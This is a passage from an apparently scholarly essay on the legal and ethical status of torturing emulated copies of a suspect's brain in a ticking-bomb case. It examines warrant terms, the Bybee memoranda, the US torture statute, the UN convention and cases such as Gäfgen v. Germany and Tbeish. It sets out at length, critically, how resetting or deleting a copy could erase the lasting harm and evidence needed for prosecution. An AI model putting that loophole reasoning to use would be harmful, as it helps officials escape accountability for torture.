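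But the officer would never feel remorse or learn that an earlier captive had known nothing. If he found the work unbearable, the police could reset him and give him the same order again. They would probably want an interrogator with practice, so they would keep the states in which he got results and delete those in which he hesitated. They would then be selecting for professional torturers, though no officer had chosen that career. The human technicians and managers would remember everything and would still be doing this work as a job.

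### What a warrant for a copy would have to say

Wagner complains that Dershowitz never sets out the requirements for a warrant. The open questions include which emergencies it would cover, whether one judge or three would decide, how strong the evidence would have to be, whether another court could review the decision, and whether an innocent captive would get compensation. Anyone designing a warrant for a copy would have to answer these questions and several new ones.

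| Term of the warrant | What the judge would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Scan | Which file the police may run, who made it and when, and how to detect changes to it |
| Information | Whether they may ask only for the address or for everything the copy knows |
| Milder methods | What they must try first, and for how long |
| Runs | How many they may start, on how many machines and from which saved states |
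| Subjective hours | The total time under torture, as the copies experience it, and how severe the pain may be |
| Stopping point | Which answers or failed searches end the authorisation |
| Deletion | Which files the police must destroy and which the court must keep |
| Review | Who speaks for the copy, who checks the recordings and who pays for mistakes |

The judge should set the limit in subjective hours. A limit of one hour by the clock would allow 100 subjective hours of torture on one machine and 10,000 on a hundred machines. The warrant would also have to specify how to count torture that several copies remember in common, such as when the police try 60 different final hours on copies that all remember the same first nine.

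Limiting the severity would be harder. Dershowitz's rule that the methods must be non-lethal gives a human captive some protection, because extreme injuries can kill, though Scarry objects that Dershowitz uses "nonlethal" as if it meant moderate. A copy could suffer any amount of pain without dying, so the rule would allow almost anything during a run. But if ending a run counts as a killing, the rule would also forbid every reset. The judge would need a direct measure of suffering, which nobody has.

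A stopping point would be easier to write into a warrant. In the earlier example, one wrong address reduced the chance that the suspect knew the location from 60% to 47%. A warrant that required at least a 50% chance would therefore end after the first failed search. The police would probably ask for a lower threshold, since 1,000 people would still be in danger.

Deletion is difficult because the court should destroy the scan so that nobody can use it again, but it needs the records to check whether the police obeyed the warrant. One compromise is to delete the scan and keep the recordings and the final state of each run in sealed storage under the court's control. But the final states are also copies of the suspect, and a later government could order the court to unseal them.

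The court also could not be sure that the police had deleted every copy. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one computer, but not that nobody copied it beforehand. Officers have to leave a house when a search warrant expires, but a hidden file would still exist after the warrant to run it had expired. The police might run it again years later to ask about an old robbery or the suspect's friends. Each time, the copy would wake up believing that the bomb had not yet gone off. The law could require a new warrant for every later run, but a court could enforce this only if it knew that the file existed.

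### Six hours for a judge

The Nation doubts that anyone would have time to get a warrant, even for a human captive. Dershowitz imagines police arresting hijackers on the morning of 11 September and torturing them to learn which buildings the other planes would hit. The police would have had about an hour and a half to arrest the men, establish what they knew, persuade a judge, torture them, and check and act on their answers.

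The judge in the standard case has more time to decide, but still faces Strauss's questions about how many lives must be at risk, how strong the evidence must be and how much pain is permissible. Strauss thinks no rule could settle these in advance. Dershowitz agrees, but says someone will have to answer them anyway, and that a judge should do it rather than a junior officer acting in secret. He is right only if somebody is going to torture, because nobody has to answer these questions where the ban on torture holds.

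Suppose the police spend three hours on the 30 painless runs described earlier, and all of them fail. With three hours left, a team that needs an hour to check each address has time to check two of the addresses the police get by torture. On the earlier figures, the team would have a 45% chance of finding the bomb, assuming the runs are independent and no false address repeats. If the judge takes an hour to hear the application, the team can check only one address, and the chance falls to 30%. The hearing would then lead to 150 more deaths on average, which a utilitarian would count against it, and the police would press the judge to sign in five minutes.

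The judge could save time by studying the case during the painless runs. But those runs would produce 300 hours of conversation, so she would have to rely on a summary from the police or their software. She would also need to hear from someone other than the police. The original's lawyer could argue against the warrant, but the original may care more about protecting the bomb plot than about the copy. An independent lawyer would know almost nothing about the case.

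The judge could settle some of the warrant's terms fairly quickly, such as the date of the scan, the number of machines and the total hours. She would find it much harder to tell whether the scan was accurate, whether the suspect knew the address, and whether pain would work on someone who had resisted everything else. The warrant could therefore limit how much torture the police used, but she would still be largely guessing about whether they should use any.

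The court could try to get more time by running an emulated judge. At 100 times normal speed, she would have 100 hours to consider the application in one hour of clock time. But Dershowitz wants an official whom the public can hold responsible, and if the court reset the emulated judge after her ruling, she would not remember making it. A human judge could sign the ruling instead, but she would be taking responsibility for 100 hours of reasoning that she had no time to check.

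## The 2002 Bybee memorandum and erased suffering

A warrant system would at least make officials admit that they wanted to torture someone. When the CIA wanted to use harsher methods on Abu Zubaydah, government lawyers instead advised that the methods were not torture. They gave this advice in two opinions dated 1 August 2002, three days before the coercion began.

The better known of the two is *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), usually called the Bybee memorandum. It came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose legal opinions bind the whole executive branch. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asked for it. Jay Bybee, who ran the office, signed it, and his deputy John Yoo wrote most of it. *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the department's ethics investigators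 at the Office of Professional Responsibility, quotes Jack Goldsmith, who later ran the Office of Legal Counsel, comparing its power to issue binding opinions to handing out "get-out-of-jail-free cards".

### The American torture statute

The memorandum interprets sections 2340 and 2340A of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1994 to carry out the UN convention. They make it a crime to commit or attempt torture outside the United States. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or death if someone dies as a result. The offender must have official authority and must specifically intend to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in his custody.

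The statute does not define severe physical pain. It defines severe mental pain or suffering as "the prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four causes:

1. Inflicting or threatening severe physical pain or suffering.
2. Using drugs or other procedures, or threatening to use them, in order to "disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality".
3. Threatening imminent death.
4. Threatening that another person will imminently suffer death, severe physical pain, or the drugs and procedures in the second item.

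If the police interrogated the copy inside the United States, other federal and state laws would apply instead. So suppose that American officers are holding the suspect and the computers abroad, and that a court accepts the copy as a person.

### Physical pain without a body

The Office of Legal Counsel began with dictionaries, which define severe pain as pain that is hard to endure. It then found the phrase in federal statutes about health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency. Those statutes define an emergency as a condition that a sensible person would expect to cause serious harm, such as organ failure, if untreated. The office concluded that physical torture requires pain as intense as the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or even death.

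This reasoning is poor. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), which replaced the memorandum, points out that the benefits statutes treat severe pain as a warning that organ failure may follow, and do not use organ failure to define how intense severe pain must be. Pain can be agonising without threatening any organ, as with a toothache.

A copy has no organs, but the 2002 test concerns the intensity of pain, so a copy's pain could still meet it. It is harder to say whether that pain is physical. In 2004, the Office of Legal Counsel separated bodily sensations from mental ones, citing dictionaries that define "physical" as relating to the body and not the mind. A defence lawyer could argue that all of a copy's pain is mental because it has no body. A prosecutor could reply that pain felt in an amputated foot is physical even though the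 foot is gone, and that the emulation reproduces the same brain activity.

The prosecutor has the better argument, because we normally call pain physical based on how it feels. Whether the court calls the pain physical or mental could decide the case, since the prosecutor would have to prove lasting harm if it were mental, but nothing in the statute requires physical pain to last. If the pain counted as physical, officers who made the copy feel a broken leg for ten hours would have committed the crime long before the reset. The reset might increase their sentence if a court regarded it as a killing that resulted from the torture.

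The 2002 memorandum treated physical pain and physical suffering as one concept. The 2004 opinion accepts that suffering can be torture without severe pain, but only if it is persistent as well as intense. Extreme exhaustion might qualify if a copy felt it throughout a run that it experienced as ten hours, unless the court went by clock time, in which the run lasted six minutes.

### Mental harm that has to last

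For mental pain, the Office of Legal Counsel read "prolonged" as requiring lasting but not necessarily permanent damage, so severe suffering during the interrogation was not enough by itself. Post-traumatic stress disorder might count because it can last months or years, but the strain of a long police interrogation would not.

A reset prevents this kind of damage. If officers terrify the copy for ten hours and then reload the file, nobody is left to have nightmares. The officers could prove that no damage remains by comparing the restored copy with the original file. They could repeat the interrogation 60 times without the harm building up, because each run would start from the same undamaged state. On this reading, erasing the suffering takes the act outside the statute, however severe the suffering was.

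Saving the final state of a run would be much riskier for the officers, because someone could later wake that copy and find it traumatised. If the officers deleted the file, they would destroy both the main witness and the lasting harm that the prosecutor would need to prove.

The 2004 opinion rejects a requirement that the harm last for months or years, but still requires it to be prolonged. It cites a Florida case, *Villeda Aldana v. Fresh Del Monte Produce*, in which the plaintiffs said that captors had repeatedly threatened to kill them while holding them at gunpoint overnight, about as long as a ten-hour run of a copy. The court called this an ordeal but rejected the torture claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged any prolonged mental harm.

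In a footnote to the same opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel closes part of the gap by explaining that harm can become prolonged while the mistreatment is still going on. Its example is a boy whose captors forced him to become a soldier at 14, then made him take drugs and threatened him with death for three to four years. By this reasoning, the copy in "White Christmas", who spends five years in the cabin, could suffer prolonged harm before anyone reset him. A 25-day run might also be long enough. Officers who wanted to stay within the law would therefore have a reason to reset the copy more often.

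Another reading would close the gap completely. The statute refers to "the prolonged mental harm caused by" the four acts, so Congress may have presumed that those acts always cause such harm. If so, a prosecutor would need to prove only the threat or the procedure. The office rejected this reading in 2004. Congress had taken the definition from a statement the Senate adopted when it approved the convention, and that statement has no "the" before "prolonged mental harm". The office did not believe that Congress had meant to change the definition by adding one word.

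### Is a reset one of the listed causes?

A prosecutor could argue that the reset is itself a procedure that profoundly disrupts the personality. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel gave drug-induced dementia, in which a person may be unable to retain new information, as one example of such a disruption. A copy that loses its memories after every run cannot retain anything new for more than ten hours.

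But the copy's memory works normally during each run, and the reset restores the personality recorded in the scan. A court would be more likely to find a profound disruption if the officers edited the copy, for example by removing its loyalty to its friends, and left it that way. A painless edit could then count as torture under the statute even if ten hours of terror followed by a reset did not.

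A prosecutor could easily find other listed causes. Switching off the copy's sight and hearing for hours could profoundly disrupt its senses, and telling it that it will be deleted in a minute looks like a threat of imminent death. The prosecutor would still have to show that these acts caused prolonged harm.

In the second opinion of 1 August 2002, the approval of waterboarding depended on that requirement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), addressed to the CIA's lawyer John Rizzo, considered ten methods that the agency wanted to use on Abu Zubaydah. Bybee accepted that waterboarding was a threat of imminent death, because any reasonable person undergoing it would feel that he was drowning, but he approved it because he concluded that it would not cause prolonged mental harm.

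The evidence came largely from courses that prepare American soldiers to resist interrogation. Of 26,829 students in the Air Force's course from 1992 to 2001, only 0.14% had to leave for psychological reasons. For waterboarding, the Office of Legal Counsel relied on what the CIA reported about Navy training. But these students knew they were on a course run by their own side and would go home afterwards, so their experience is weak evidence of how a captive would react. Officers who reset a copy after interrogation would not need such comparisons.

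The fourth cause, a threat against another person, is riskier for the officers because it could involve the original. Suppose they tell him in his cell that they are about to torture his copy. He may suffer lasting harm, and resetting the copy won't make him forget the threat. If the court treats the copy as another person, the officers have threatened someone else, and under the 2002 opinion the prisoner needs no relationship with that person. If the court treats the copy as the suspect himself, they have threatened him directly, which the first cause covers. The officers could avoid both problems by never telling him about the copy.

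### What the officer intends

The Office of Legal Counsel also read the specific intent requirement narrowly. It said that severe pain must be the defendant's "precise objective", and that in theory he could know pain was certain without intending it. It borrowed a Supreme Court example of a man who robs a bank so that the police will catch him and he can get treatment for alcoholism in prison. He knowingly takes the money by force but does not intend to keep it. The office conceded that a jury would usually infer intent from knowledge.

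The robber is not much like an interrogator, because he can get what he wants even if the bank recovers its money at once. An interrogator who uses pain to make a copy talk needs the pain to happen for his method to work. He therefore intends the pain as a means, even if he would have preferred the copy to talk without it.

The narrow reading helps the defendant more when the pain is mental. The office said that he is guilty only if he intends the prolonged harm itself, and that an honest belief that no such harm would follow is a complete defence. He could support his claim of good faith by consulting experts or reading the professional literature. Scheduling a reset before the interrogation would be even better evidence that he expected no prolonged harm.

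An officer who decides to reset the copy only afterwards could still be guilty, even though the harm did not last. Suppose he tries to leave the copy permanently broken, then panics and erases it. He intended lasting harm when he acted, and the Office of Legal Counsel noted in 2004 that the statute also punishes attempts. The prosecutor would have difficulty proving what he had planned.

The 2004 opinion declines to define specific intent precisely, but it rules out two excuses that matter in a ticking-bomb case. An officer's good motive, such as protecting national security, does not change what he intended. He also cannot excuse himself by saying that the victim could have stopped the torture by cooperating.

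### The president's powers and the emergency defences

After defining torture, the Office of Legal Counsel argued in 2002 that even an act that met the definition might go unpunished. It first argued that Congress could no more control the president's interrogation of enemy combatants than decide how to fight a battle. It concluded that applying the statute to interrogations he ordered as commander-in-chief would be unconstitutional.

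This argument is doubtful because the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. If the argument were right, it would protect the torture of a captured enemy fighter or of his copy, with or without a reset, and would set no limit on the pain. It would not help ordinary police investigating a crime.

The next argument was the necessity defence, the plea that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. The office thought the defence would be stronger if officials were more certain that the captive had the information, and if an attack was more likely or more damaging. It wrote that any harm during an interrogation would "pale to insignificance" beside an attack that could kill hundreds or thousands of people. This resembles the ticking-bomb argument, but the sleeper cells and possible attacks the office described are much less definite than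 a bomb due to explode in six hours.

The office acknowledged that a defendant cannot plead necessity if he knows of a less harmful option. Copying would make this condition harder to meet, because officers could try dozens of painless runs first. A reset might help them when the harms are weighed, but the court would do the weighing, and it could count the ten hours of suffering even if the copy had forgotten them.

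A defendant also cannot plead necessity if the legislature has ruled it out. The UN convention says that no exceptional circumstances justify torture. Congress did not repeat this in the statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel took the omission to mean that the defence was available. The omission is weak evidence for that reading, because Congress passed the statute to carry out the convention.

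Finally, the office argued that an interrogator could claim to be defending others. It relied on Michael Moore, a philosopher who holds that torturing the innocent is permissible above a certain threshold. Moore argued that someone culpable for helping to create a threat may be tortured if nothing else will stop it. He did not extend this argument to an innocent person who learns of a planned attack from a spouse. An interrogator who used it to justify torturing a copy would have to convince the court that the copy shared the suspect's guilt.

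### Withdrawal and investigation

The memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, soon after the public learned of abuse in American military prisons in Iraq. Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, called it "blatantly wrong". The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended it as the sort of detached legal analysis that government lawyers should provide. The administration withdrew it that month, and Gonzales told reporters that some of its discussion was irrelevant and unnecessary.

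Daniel Levin, then acting head of the office, signed the replacement memorandum on 30 December 2004. It drops the discussion of presidential power and the emergency defences as unnecessary, without deciding whether the arguments were right. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel said it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not think any of their conclusions would change. The department had given up the organ-failure test but still considered the methods it had approved legal.

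The office wrote further secret opinions in 2005. *Memoranda on Standards of Conduct of Interrogation (“Torture Memos”)*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, says these narrowed the definition of torture again. On 22 January 2009, President Obama ordered officials not to rely on any interpretation of interrogation law the department issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009. The order covers the 2004 opinion as well as the memorandum, but it could not change the statute, which still requires prolonged mental harm. An officer who reset a copy could no longer rely on these opinions, but his lawyer could make the same argument from the statute's wording.

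The Office of Professional Responsibility began its formal investigation in October 2004 and finished in July 2009. It worked without most of Yoo's emails, which had been deleted. It concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by violating his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty.

The department did not adopt these findings. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official, decided that both men had shown poor judgment but had not committed professional misconduct, so the department did not refer them to state bar authorities for discipline.

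### The treaty's definition

The UN convention's definition of torture does not require the harm to last. If officers cause a copy severe mental suffering for ten hours to get information, that suffering counts even if they later reset the copy. The words "prolonged mental harm" come from an understanding, or statement of interpretation, that the United States attached when it ratified the convention.

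Yoo defended the American wording in a letter to Gonzales for the Office of Legal Counsel (2002), also dated 1 August. He argued that a country is bound only by what it agrees to, so an interrogation that complied with the statute also complied with the convention. He added that no other country seemed to have objected to the American definition. Riggs (2020) argues that requiring prolonged mental harm departs from standard torture law and disregards the convention.

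Yoo accepted that a country cannot attach a condition that defeats a treaty's object and purpose. He thought the American condition passed this test because the United States had not reserved a right to torture. That answer is less convincing for copies, because they would have almost no protection from mental torture if officers could cause any amount of mental suffering and then make it legal with a reset. Even if Yoo was right about the United States, other countries could not rely on a condition they had not attached themselves.

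### Narrowing the definition first

About 30 of the memorandum's 46 pages, excluding the appendix, discuss what counts as torture. The Office of Legal Counsel turned to presidential power and the emergency defences only after that. The order matters because an official who relies on an exception has to explain why his case is exceptional. To plead necessity, for example, he needs evidence of an attack and a reason to think that milder methods would fail.

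An official who says his act was not torture needs none of this. If erased suffering falls outside the definition of torture, the statute would allow officers to terrify and reset a copy to solve a burglary, or to practise their methods when nobody was in danger. Their conduct might still be cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which the convention requires governments to prevent, but the torture statute does not punish that.

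A ban without exceptions would not solve the problem if it defined torture the same way. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 2004 that the statute has no exception for torture done for a good reason. But in the same opinion it kept the requirement of lasting mental harm. Officers who reset a copy would not need an exception, because the reset would leave no lasting harm.

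## The absolute ban on torture applied to copies

If a court decides that erased suffering can still be torture, officials who torture a copy need an exception, and international law offers none. Lawyers describe the ban on torture as absolute, non-derogable and peremptory. A rule can have one of these properties and lack another, though people often treat the words as synonyms.

### Absolute, non-derogable and peremptory

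A ban is absolute if no competing interest can outweigh it. Article 2(2) of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) bars governments from using war, political instability or any other emergency "as a justification of torture". Article 2(3) also rules out superior orders as a justification. The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, reads Article 2(2) as making the ban absolute and non-derogable.

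The ban on torture is non-derogable, meaning that a state cannot suspend it, even in a war or public emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 7. Article 4 lets a government suspend many of the Covenant's rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but not this ban. The European Convention on Human Rights works the same way, with the ban in Article 3 and the rules on suspension in Article 15.

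Some non-derogable rights are not absolute. Under the Covenant, a government can never suspend freedom of religion, but it can restrict religious practices by law to protect public safety. So the fact that no state may suspend the torture ban does not prove that the ban is absolute. The ban's lack of listed exceptions is better evidence, since the European Convention does list permitted restrictions on religion, speech and privacy.

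A peremptory norm is a rule that states cannot contract out of. Few lawyers would apply the term to the Covenant's ban on imprisoning someone merely because he cannot fulfil a contract, even though that ban has no exceptions and no state may suspend it. The International Court of Justice (2012) held in *Belgium v. Senegal* that the torture ban is peremptory and that it is part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A government that withdrew from the UN convention would therefore still have no right to torture. If copies count as persons, two governments also could not make a valid treaty to exchange scans of their prisoners so that each could torture the other's.

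The ban's peremptory status does not extend to every duty in the convention. Belgium sued Senegal for failing to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. According to the International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal*, the Court found that Senegal's duty to prosecute covered only acts committed after the convention took effect there in June 1987, five years after Habré came to power. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban on lesser cruelty is peremptory, as the writers Knowles cites show. That would matter if a court found a run cruel but short of torture.

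### A threat made to find a kidnapped child

In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights applied the ban on torture to something close to a ticking-bomb case. In September 2002, a law student called Magnus Gäfgen lured an 11-year-old boy to his flat in Frankfurt, killed him, and demanded a million euros from the boy's family. The police arrested Gäfgen after he collected the ransom. They hoped the boy was still alive, and Gäfgen claimed two other men were holding him in a hut by a lake.

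The next morning the deputy chief of police, Daschner, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and to have it inflicted if necessary. Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed this. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was coming by helicopter who could cause him unbearable pain without leaving a trace, and imitated the sound of the rotor blades. About ten minutes later, Gäfgen told him where the body was.

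The threat quickly got true information from a man who had it, as the knowledge and efficacy premises require. But it could not save the boy, who had died before the police arrested anyone.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the officers were trying to save a child's life, but held that this made no legal difference. It said that Article 3 allows no "balancing of interests", whatever the captive has done and whatever motivates the authorities. The proportion premise and the liability premise therefore cannot justify torture under Article 3. If Article 3 protects the copy in the standard case, the police may not torture it to save 1,000 people or a million, however much of the bomber's guilt it shares. They may not torture it even if they can show that 30 painless runs have failed.

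The Court classed the threat as inhuman treatment, not torture. It took into account that the interrogation under threat lasted about ten minutes, and noted that Gäfgen had no medical certificates showing long-term psychological harm. A lawyer defending officers who reset copies could use this, because a reset copy could never have such a certificate. But Article 3 bans inhuman treatment as absolutely as torture, so the officers would still have violated it. The argument might help them more under the UN convention, because Article 2(2) mentions only torture.

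German courts convicted both officers but gave them only suspended fines. The European judges thought the fines were far too light to deter anyone, and found by 11 votes to 6 that Germany had violated Article 3. Three judges in the majority doubted that heavier sentences would deter much. They thought the best remedy would have been to keep the evidence obtained through the threat out of Gäfgen's trial.

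### Greer's doubts and Mavronicola's answer

Strasbourg Observers (2020), a blog about the European Court, found up to 324 later judgments that refer to *Gäfgen*, 183 of them in connection with Article 3. It also quotes the legal scholar Steven Greer, who thinks the case shows how a "conceptually flawed interpretation" of a fundamental norm can produce injustice, a result he calls "legal fetishism".

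One of Greer's main arguments is that two people's rights against inhuman treatment can conflict. A child whom a kidnapper has tied up without food is suffering inhuman treatment, and the state has a duty to protect him from it. If the police can rescue him only by threatening the kidnapper, they cannot fully respect both rights. Greer concludes that the two rights cannot both be absolute.

Natasa Mavronicola, another legal scholar, answers by separating the duty not to torture from the duty to protect people from others. The police can always fulfil the duty not to torture by refraining from it. The duty to protect is more limited and never requires them to use torture. On this account, the two duties do not conflict, even when the police cannot save the child. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly that the right to life required Germany to protect the boy, but not by violating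 Article 3.

Mavronicola seems right that the ban is consistent, but a consistent rule can still be unjust, and a utilitarian will ask why what the police do should matter more than what they fail to prevent. Copying could sharpen this disagreement. Suppose a gang is torturing 6,000 copies of kidnapped people, and the police hold the only man who knows where the computers are. If the law protects copies, Greer can point to 6,000 victims instead of one, but on Mavronicola's view the police still may not torture the man.

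### Necessity as a defence after the fact

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Israeli government used the ticking-bomb argument before the country's Supreme Court. Its security service had been shaking suspects violently and making them crouch on the tips of their toes. It had also tied them in a painful position on a low, tilted chair, with a sack over the head and very loud music playing. The judges called the bans on torture and on cruel or degrading treatment "absolute", with no exceptions and no room for balancing, and held that the service had no authority to use these methods.

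The Supreme Court of Israel accepted that an interrogator who faced prosecution might be able to plead necessity. The government argued that if necessity would protect the interrogator afterwards, his superiors could authorise his methods beforehand. The Court disagreed. It described a necessary act as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", and said that such an act could not be the basis for general rules about interrogation. Only legislation could give such authority, and the Court took no position on whether parliament should pass it.

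This reasoning would be a serious obstacle for anyone who set up a system for torturing copies. Officials who had bought the scanner, tested the software interrogator and written its instructions months earlier could not claim to have been improvising, though an officer who decided on the spot to hurt a copy might.

The Supreme Court of Israel was more generous to interrogators in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018). The security service suspected that Firas Tbeish, a member of Hamas, knew about hidden weapons and a planned attack. In September 2012 interrogators used what the government called "special means" on him. He gave information that led them to weapons and helped them question other suspects, one of whom admitted planning a kidnapping. Tbeish said interrogators had beaten him, forced him into painful positions and shaken him until he lost consciousness. They denied much of this,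 and the attorney general decided not to open a criminal investigation.

The Court upheld that decision. It ruled that the interrogator's action has to be immediately necessary but the danger need not be immediate, so nobody had to know when the attack would happen. It also saw no point in starting criminal proceedings if prosecutors were already convinced that necessity applied. The standard case, with its six-hour deadline, is much more urgent than *Tbeish*. If the Court's reasoning applied to copies, interrogators might be able to plead necessity long before a bomb had been set to go off.

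### What counts as torture under an absolute ban?

A court can accept necessity and still call the ban absolute if it finds that the act was not torture. According to Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine*, the Israeli judges confirmed in an earlier case, *Abu Ghosh*, that necessity cannot cover methods that amount to torture. In *Tbeish*, they held that Tbeish had not proved he was tortured. The interrogators' methods were secret, so the government described them at a closed hearing that Tbeish's lawyers did not attend.

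Nils Melzer, then the UN special rapporteur on torture, called the government's argument in the Abu Ghosh case unacceptable. He said that an interrogation technique amounts to torture if it intentionally causes enough pain or suffering to make the victim confess or cooperate (Scoop, 2018). On this view, interrogators cannot say that a method hurt enough to work but not enough to be torture. OMCT, an anti-torture organisation, gave its piece on *Tbeish* the title *It's now even more official torture is legal in Israel*.

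Melzer's test may be too broad, because a nervous captive might talk after only mild discomfort, and the UN convention requires severe pain or suffering. But the test fits the standard case well. The police want to hurt the copy only because it has resisted every milder method, and pain that makes someone so determined talk is very likely to be severe.

Duration could also be disputed, because the European Court of Human Rights considers it when deciding how serious ill-treatment was. If a copy runs faster than a human brain, a judge who went by the clock might treat a ten-hour run as a brief interrogation, even though it lasted much longer for the copy. But the court also considers the effects on the victim, which gives the judge a good reason to measure duration in the copy's own time.

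Any of this would be hard to prove after a reset. When an official questioned Tbeish nearly two years later, he said he could not recall the details of his interrogation and relied on earlier statements to his lawyer. The Supreme Court of Israel held this against him. A reset copy would be in a worse position, because it would have no earlier statement to rely on unless someone had recorded one during the run.

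European judges require a government to give a plausible explanation when someone enters police custody healthy and leaves injured. This rule might help protect copies, but it would need adapting because a reset copy has no injuries. A court could require the police to account for every run, and could assume the worst about any run whose recording was missing. This would be a new rule, but without something like it, officers could protect themselves by deleting the evidence.

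### Does the ban protect the copy?

An absolute ban on torture rules out weighing the torture against the lives it might save, but only if the ban protects the victim. If it does not protect the copy, the police do not need to argue that saving 1,000 lives justifies the torture.

The police's lawyer could argue that governments agreed to protect members of our species, and that the copy is software, whatever its memories. The preamble to the United Nations convention refers to "the human family" and "the human person", and the judgment in *Gäfgen* describes the right as belonging to every human being. The lawyer could add that it would be unfair to convict an officer of torturing a kind of victim that no legislature had mentioned.

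The copy's lawyer could answer that the convention does not define a person by birth or biology. Its purpose is to stop officials from deliberately causing severe suffering, and the copy has a human mind, so it suffers as a man would. It would be odd to protect a man while his mind runs on neurons but not when the same thoughts run on a computer. A government worried about fairness to officers could amend its criminal law before anyone builds the first emulation.

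Existing statements about new forms of torture do not settle this disagreement, because they concern new ways of torturing people, and the police may deny that a copy is a person. Poole argues that the treaties leave no category of human being unprotected, and that officials cannot defend a method by saying it is too new to have been banned. The UN Committee against Torture also expects methods of torture to keep changing. In a 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Melzer discussed "cybertorture" and explained how torturers can cause severe mental suffering without physical pain. These points count against an officer who says that torture requires a body to hurt.

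Article 16 of the Covenant gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law, and no state may suspend it. A copy could rely on this right only if a court decided that "everyone" includes copies.

If the court does decide this, the police may not torture the copy in any run. They also may not send its file to a country where it would be in danger of torture, because Article 3 of the United Nations convention forbids sending a person there. That rule would be much harder to enforce for a file than for a person being put on an aeroplane, since an officer could transmit the file in moments and keep the copy he already had.

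Articles 12 to 14 would give the copy a right to complain, a prompt investigation, compensation and as full a rehabilitation as possible. A reset copy needs no rehabilitation, but it would not know that it had been tortured, so it would not complain. Article 12 partly solves this problem by requiring the authorities to investigate whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that torture has happened, even if nobody complains. It is less clear who should receive the compensation if the police did not save the final state of the run.

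If the original were a prisoner of war, his copy might have stronger protection. Knowles quotes the Third Geneva Convention, which forbids any form of coercion to get information from such prisoners, whether or not it amounts to torture. A court that gave the copy the same status would also have to forbid milder pressure, such as a threat to delete it.

### Protecting the original

Suppose the law does not protect the copy. The original is still a human being in custody, and the police could use the copy to torture him. They might play him its screams, or tell him that it will suffer until he gives them the address.

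A threat of torture can itself violate the ban. In *Gäfgen*, the European Court of Human Rights held that such a threat is at least inhuman treatment if it is real and immediate enough, and that fear of physical torture can be mental torture. But Gäfgen feared for himself, whereas a suspect forced to watch what is done to his copy is physically safe.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seumas Miller discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Davis, in which interrogators torture a prisoner's friend in the next room to make the prisoner talk. Davis thinks the prisoner is suffering terribly but is not himself a victim of torture. If the interrogators were only pretending to hurt the friend, the prisoner would suffer just as much, but they would seem to be torturing nobody. Miller mostly agrees, but suggests there may be exceptions for very close relationships, such as that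 between a parent and child.

The argument from pretence is weak. A mock execution is also a pretence, and Miller accepts that it may be torture. Whether either is torture surely depends on how badly the prisoner suffers and whether the officials intend it. Some suspects would not care what happened to a piece of software, while others would feel that they were watching a brother, or themselves. If the police torture the copy in front of the original because they expect this to break him, they can hardly claim that they did not mean to make him suffer. Under the UN convention, this might count as torture of the original even if the copy had no more legal rights than a recording.

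As with the American statute, the police could avoid this problem by never telling the original about the copy.

The Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture, a regional treaty from 1985, defines torture more broadly. Its definition includes methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish his mental capacities, even if they cause no pain or anguish. A harmless scan does neither to the original, so this clause would rarely protect him. The clause would matter much more if the law protected the copy. Editing out the copy's loyalty to its friends could then be torture, even if the edit were painless and did no lasting harm. A reset, which restores the saved personality, is harder to classify. The treaty binds only the countries in the Americas that have joined it, and the United States has not.

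The original's right to privacy covers more of what the police do, because they have to scan his brain before they can run a copy, and the scan contains far more than the address. But this right is not absolute. Under Article 8 of the European Convention, the authorities may interfere with someone's private life if the law allows it and it is necessary for a purpose such as protecting public safety or preventing crime. They may also suspend the right in a serious enough national emergency.

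The police could therefore still use the ticking-bomb argument to justify scanning the original without his consent, though not to justify torturing anyone whom Article 3 protects. With 1,000 lives at risk, many judges would probably accept that argument, provided the police had legal authority and kept the intrusion as small as they could. If the law does not protect the copy, these judges might then treat its torture as only a further use of the original's data.

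### Using the copy's answers in court

If the copy gives the address and the police find the bomb, prosecutors may want to use the copy's statements as evidence at the original's trial.

The right not to incriminate oneself might prevent this. The European Court of Human Rights says that prosecutors must prove their case without evidence obtained by coercion or oppression against the will of the accused. The police would claim that they had left the original's will alone, since he never said a word. They could compare the scan to a blood sample, which the Court allows them to take because the blood exists whether or not the suspect wants to cooperate. The comparison is weak because a laboratory measures what is in the blood, whereas the copy understands a question and decides whether to answer it. If the police could question a copy whenever a suspect refused to talk, the right to silence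 would protect very little.

*The Constitutional Grey in Black Mirror's White Christmas* considers how American courts might treat the confession from Joe Potter's copy. Joe could argue that the copy is an extension of himself, so the police violated his Fifth Amendment rights by interrogating it, or that the scan resembles private papers containing his testimony. The essay treats both arguments as attractive but says the current Supreme Court would probably reject them. The Court might compare the copy to the prediction programs that police already use, or the scan to a blood or handwriting sample, which becomes informative only when an expert analyses it.

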